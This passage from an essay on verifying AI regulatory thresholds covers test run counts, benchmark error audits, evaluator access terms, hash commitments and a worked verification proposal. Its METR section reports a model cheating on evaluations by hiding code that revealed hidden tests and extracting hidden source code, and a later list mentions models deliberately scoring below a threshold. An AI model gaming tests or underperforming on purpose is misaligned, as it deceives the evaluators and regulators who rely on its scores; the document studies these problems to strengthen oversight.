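| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten runs, the law would wrongly restrict more than a third of models whose true rate is 40 per cent, and would miss one in six of those at 60 per cent. A hundred runs would prevent most of these errors. They would use up to 10 billion tokens, or $100,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. A company that spends tens of millions of euros on training could afford that.

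The "undetermined" verdict from Liu's plan would show when doubt remains. If the regulator called a model high-risk only when the whole 95 per cent interval for its success rate lay above half, the model would need at least nine successes in ten runs, or at least 61 in a hundred, to be called high-risk. The law would also have to say what happens to undetermined models. A cautious legislator might treat them as high-risk until the developer pays for more runs.

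More runs on the same network don't show how a model would do on other networks. A model that always succeeds against half of all company networks and never against the rest would score either 0 or 100 per cent on a single network, however often the tester repeated the run. AISI's May results included only two simulated networks, so a serious threshold would need many more.

A developer that runs the test itself could also repeat it and report only the result it likes. If its model's true success rate is exactly 50 per cent, one set of ten runs has a 38 per cent chance of falling short of the pass mark. If the developer runs three sets and submits the lowest, the chance rises to 76 per cent. Critics feared that the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves had been chosen in the same way. The remedy is to register every run before it starts and count them all.

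### When the model cheats

Even with enough runs, testers have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve, roughly of this form:

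chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies an invented pass mark of 40 hours, about one working week.

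| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above, but very uncertain |
| as success | over 270 hours | not stated | above |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although METR used the same runs for all of them. The higher estimates are unstable because METR needs failures on long tasks to estimate where success drops to half. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

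Counting cheating as failure is reasonable in a test of honest software engineering, but it makes less sense for a threshold on hacking, because a model that breaks into the test to steal the answers has shown some of the skill that worries regulators. For a hacking test, it might be safer to count cheating as success or report it separately. Either choice is defensible, but the regulator has to choose before anyone sees the scores.

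METR could count only the cheating attempts it detected, and it believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To check the count, an outsider would need the full logs and a written definition of cheating. Two reviewers could then label the logs independently and publish how often they disagreed.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it. This expert judgement may be sound, but an outsider could not reproduce it from the time-horizon tasks.

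### Errors in the benchmarks

The arithmetic so far assumes that correct answers are marked correct. Recent audits show that this assumption often fails, even for benchmarks that specialists wrote and reviewed.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly secret. Mathematicians wrote and vetted them, but a 2026 review found errors in 42 per cent. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI had already found an error in its grading software in January 2026 and raised the scores of five models or model settings that had answered the affected problem correctly.

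Outsiders had little chance of finding most of these errors, because only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. Epoch AI deserves credit for checking its own test and publishing the result. It also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. For the hardest tier, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The access did not visibly help OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which over two runs solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen and three of the 28 it had seen. These numbers are too small to rule out an advantage, but the comparison was possible only because Epoch AI held some problems back.

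SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to repair, has the opposite problem because everything in it is public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used any other name failed.

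That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests would probably have scored about 84 per cent, and the best model had reached 80.9. If a law had set its pass mark at 90 per cent, perhaps only models that had memorised answers would have reached it. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

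OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. Some broken tasks rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete work. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if 30 per cent were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

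Because the tasks were public, outsiders could find the faults. One outsider audited SWE-Bench Pro, judged 15 to 24 per cent of the cases unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers but got no reply (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*). The audit appears to date from the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis also dropped the benchmark from its rankings before OpenAI dropped it, because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

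Benchmark makers can ignore a complaint like that one, but a regulator that uses a benchmark as a legal threshold should have to respond. It would need a deadline for replying and a rule for removing faulty items, and it would have to recalculate earlier verdicts when it removes them.

### Access to the model and the right to publish

Outside evaluators often have to accept the developer's conditions to get access to a closed model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited chain of thought. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR had accepted similar terms for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

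METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Because METR disclosed these terms, readers can take them into account, but a developer can still stop cooperating with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

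NIST's AI centre also depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release, including in classified settings. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. This is better access than most outsiders get, because safeguards can make a model refuse to hack even when it knows how. But the agreements are voluntary, and the tests measure what a model can do without showing whether any threshold is set at the right level.

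The European Commission no longer has to rely on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May 2026, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet discussed access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to run evaluations and order corrective steps as well as impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

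*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, to the computers that host it, and to anything the developer's employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the inspectors' work, which keeps a developer that hosts the model from recording the questions in a secret test.

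The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the developer can object to an appointment. These safeguards are stronger than those in METR's arrangement with OpenAI. However, the experts may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information, and the regulation's rules on experts give them no right to publish their findings.

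*Article 92* allows the European Commission to evaluate a model either to check whether its developer complies with the Act, when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Neither purpose covers checking whether 10^25 FLOP is the right threshold. The Commission could still learn something about the threshold if its tests repeatedly found ordinary models above it, but the article does not require it to publish that evidence.

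According to Mondaq, some of the AI Office's first formal requests for information covered independent external evaluations, and the office can then test a model itself if the answers are inadequate. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August instead of 29 August.

### Laboratories, hidden data and audits

Cryptography has a long-established system for testing products. A vendor takes its module to a private laboratory accredited by NIST, which tests it against FIPS 140-3. NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. The vendor pays the laboratory, which is a conflict of interest, but accreditation and the government's review limit it. The laboratory checks only compliance with the standard, and modules that implemented Dual_EC_DRBG had to use the NSA's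 suspicious constants to pass.

A similar laboratory for AI would have a harder job because an AI model may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, whereas a correct cipher always gives the same output for the same key and message.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data, is still small. It launched with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks (NIST, 2026). A public leaderboard gives each score with its uncertainty. The people who write the tests are separate from those who build the models, and NIST can repeat a run under the same conditions. But the programme has no pass mark to verify. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that results on its small set of tasks may not carry over to others.

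Audits of AI companies mostly check whether a company did what it promised. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. An auditor hired under the White House accord may find that a company tested its model exactly as promised, even if the company had promised ten runs and a pass mark without justifying either.

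| Procedure | Status | Does it check the parameter or compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited laboratories for cryptographic modules | binding for federal agencies that use such modules | compliance |
| NIST's hidden-data evaluation | voluntary | neither; it measures performance without a pass mark |
| Agreements between NIST's AI centre and developers | voluntary | neither publicly; they allow tests of what a model can do |
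| European Commission evaluations | binding | compliance, and the risks of particular models |
| California's SB 53 | binding | compliance with disclosure duties |
| White House accord | voluntary | compliance with internal controls |

None of these procedures requires anyone to check whether the parameter itself is sound.

### Publishing a hash of a secret test

Three tools could give outsiders some of the missing evidence, although none of the AI rules described so far requires them. The easiest to use is a hash commitment. Before testing any model, the keeper of a secret benchmark puts the questions, answers, scoring code and pass mark in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. When the keeper retires the benchmark, it releases the file. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the published hash.

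The random number prevents guessing. If the keeper hashed only a pass mark between 0 and 100, a developer could hash all 101 whole numbers and see which one matched.

If the hashes match, the keeper has not altered the file since publishing its hash. It could not, for instance, have lowered the pass mark after seeing a rival's score. The match doesn't prove that the answers are right, that the pass mark is sensible, or that nobody leaked the questions. Outsiders also need the logs to confirm that the keeper used that file in the test. A dishonest keeper could publish hashes of fifty versions of a test and later reveal only the one that gave the verdict it wanted, so a regulator should accept only one numbered commitment for each test.

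The keeper can also hash every item separately, which allows an audit without revealing the whole benchmark. Suppose the keeper publishes hashes for 200 items, and a public lottery then picks 20 of the items for outside experts to examine. The chance that all 20 look sound is less than 1 per cent if 40 of the 200 are faulty, but about a third if only ten are. A small sample would therefore have exposed a benchmark with as many errors as FrontierMath had, but it would often miss a few bad items. The keeper also has to replace the items it reveals.

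### Sealed hardware and paid attacks

Confidential computing can help when the developer doesn't want to hand over its model and the keeper doesn't want to hand over its test. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, then sign a statement identifying the program they ran. The developer could load the model, the keeper could load the test, and both would receive only the score. If the signed statement included hashes of the model and the test file, an outsider could later confirm which files produced the result.

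This would show that a particular program processed particular files, as long as the chip is secure and its manufacturer is honest. It would not show whether the developer later released the same model or had trained it to do badly on purpose. A network simulation is harder to seal than a list of questions, because the model has to operate many connected machines. These methods are still being developed. In March 2026, NIST's AI centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

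The third tool is to pay people to break the test. Cryptographers attacked the AES candidates mainly for prestige and publications, but finding a wrong answer in a benchmark brings little of either. A regulator could offer prizes for showing that:

- an item rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one
- a model can pass without the ability that the test is meant to measure
- a model with the ability can deliberately score below the threshold.

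A successful entry proves the test has a flaw, and anyone with access to the item can confirm it. If nobody claims a prize, that is much weaker evidence that the test is sound, because the reward may have been too small or the entrants may have seen too few of the items.

AI models could do some of this work cheaply. OpenAI used its own agents to audit SWE-Bench Pro, and Epoch AI used AI to find errors in FrontierMath. GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in METR's tasks unprompted. But a regulator should not let a developer's online model inspect a secret test that the developer will later take, because the questions could end up in the developer's logs.

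### A worked verification

These tools could let an outsider check the invented law. The steps below are a proposal, with the parts that already exist noted in each.

1. **Publish the rule and its reasons.** The regulator states which victims it is worried about, why the pass mark is 50 per cent, how many tokens a model may use and how it will treat cheating. It takes comments and answers them. NIST already does this for cryptographic standards, but for AI benchmarks it has only issued draft guidance.
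2. **Commit to the test.** The keeper builds 20 simulated networks and publishes a separate hash of each. AISI has shown that such simulations are possible. The commitment is only a proposal.
3. **Open a sample.** A public lottery picks four networks. Outside experts examine them, and anyone can claim a prize for finding a flaw. The other 16 stay hidden. NIST already runs tests on hidden data, but no rule provides for the lottery or the prizes.
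4. **Get the model.** The developer supplies the version it plans to release and another without safeguards. The Commission can compel access to models on the European market, while American agencies rely on agreements.
5. **Run the test twice.** Two teams that don't work for the developer each make five registered runs on every hidden network, 160 runs in all. Evaluators have the technical means to do this, but no law requires a second team.
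6. **Publish the result.** The report gives every run, the cheating attempts, the interval and a verdict of above, below or undetermined. The developer can ask for the removal of trade secrets but cannot block a conclusion. Outside evaluators such as METR do not have this right today.
7. **Reveal the test later.** When the keeper retires the networks, it releases the files and logs so that others can check the hashes and recalculate the scores. This, too, is only a proposal.

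Even 160 runs would leave a wide margin of error. Suppose a model's success rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 16 networks, the 95 per cent interval for its average would extend about 16 points either way, so the verdict for a model that averaged 60 per cent would be "undetermined". Running each network a hundred times would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 16 networks. The keeper would need about 64 networks to halve the margin.

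Building that many realistic networks would be expensive, which is a reason for several governments to share the cost. It would also make the secret harder to keep. A regulator with less money could choose a wider undetermined zone and test the models in it by other means.

The last step works only if the keeper can eventually publish the items. A simulated company network may become safe to release once software makers have fixed its flaws, but the answers to a chemistry test like DualChem may stay dangerous for decades. For such a test, the keeper could publish the hashes and the scoring rule, but reviewers with security clearances would have to inspect the questions, as they did with Skipjack. The hashes would at least let those reviewers confirm that the government used the test they had approved.
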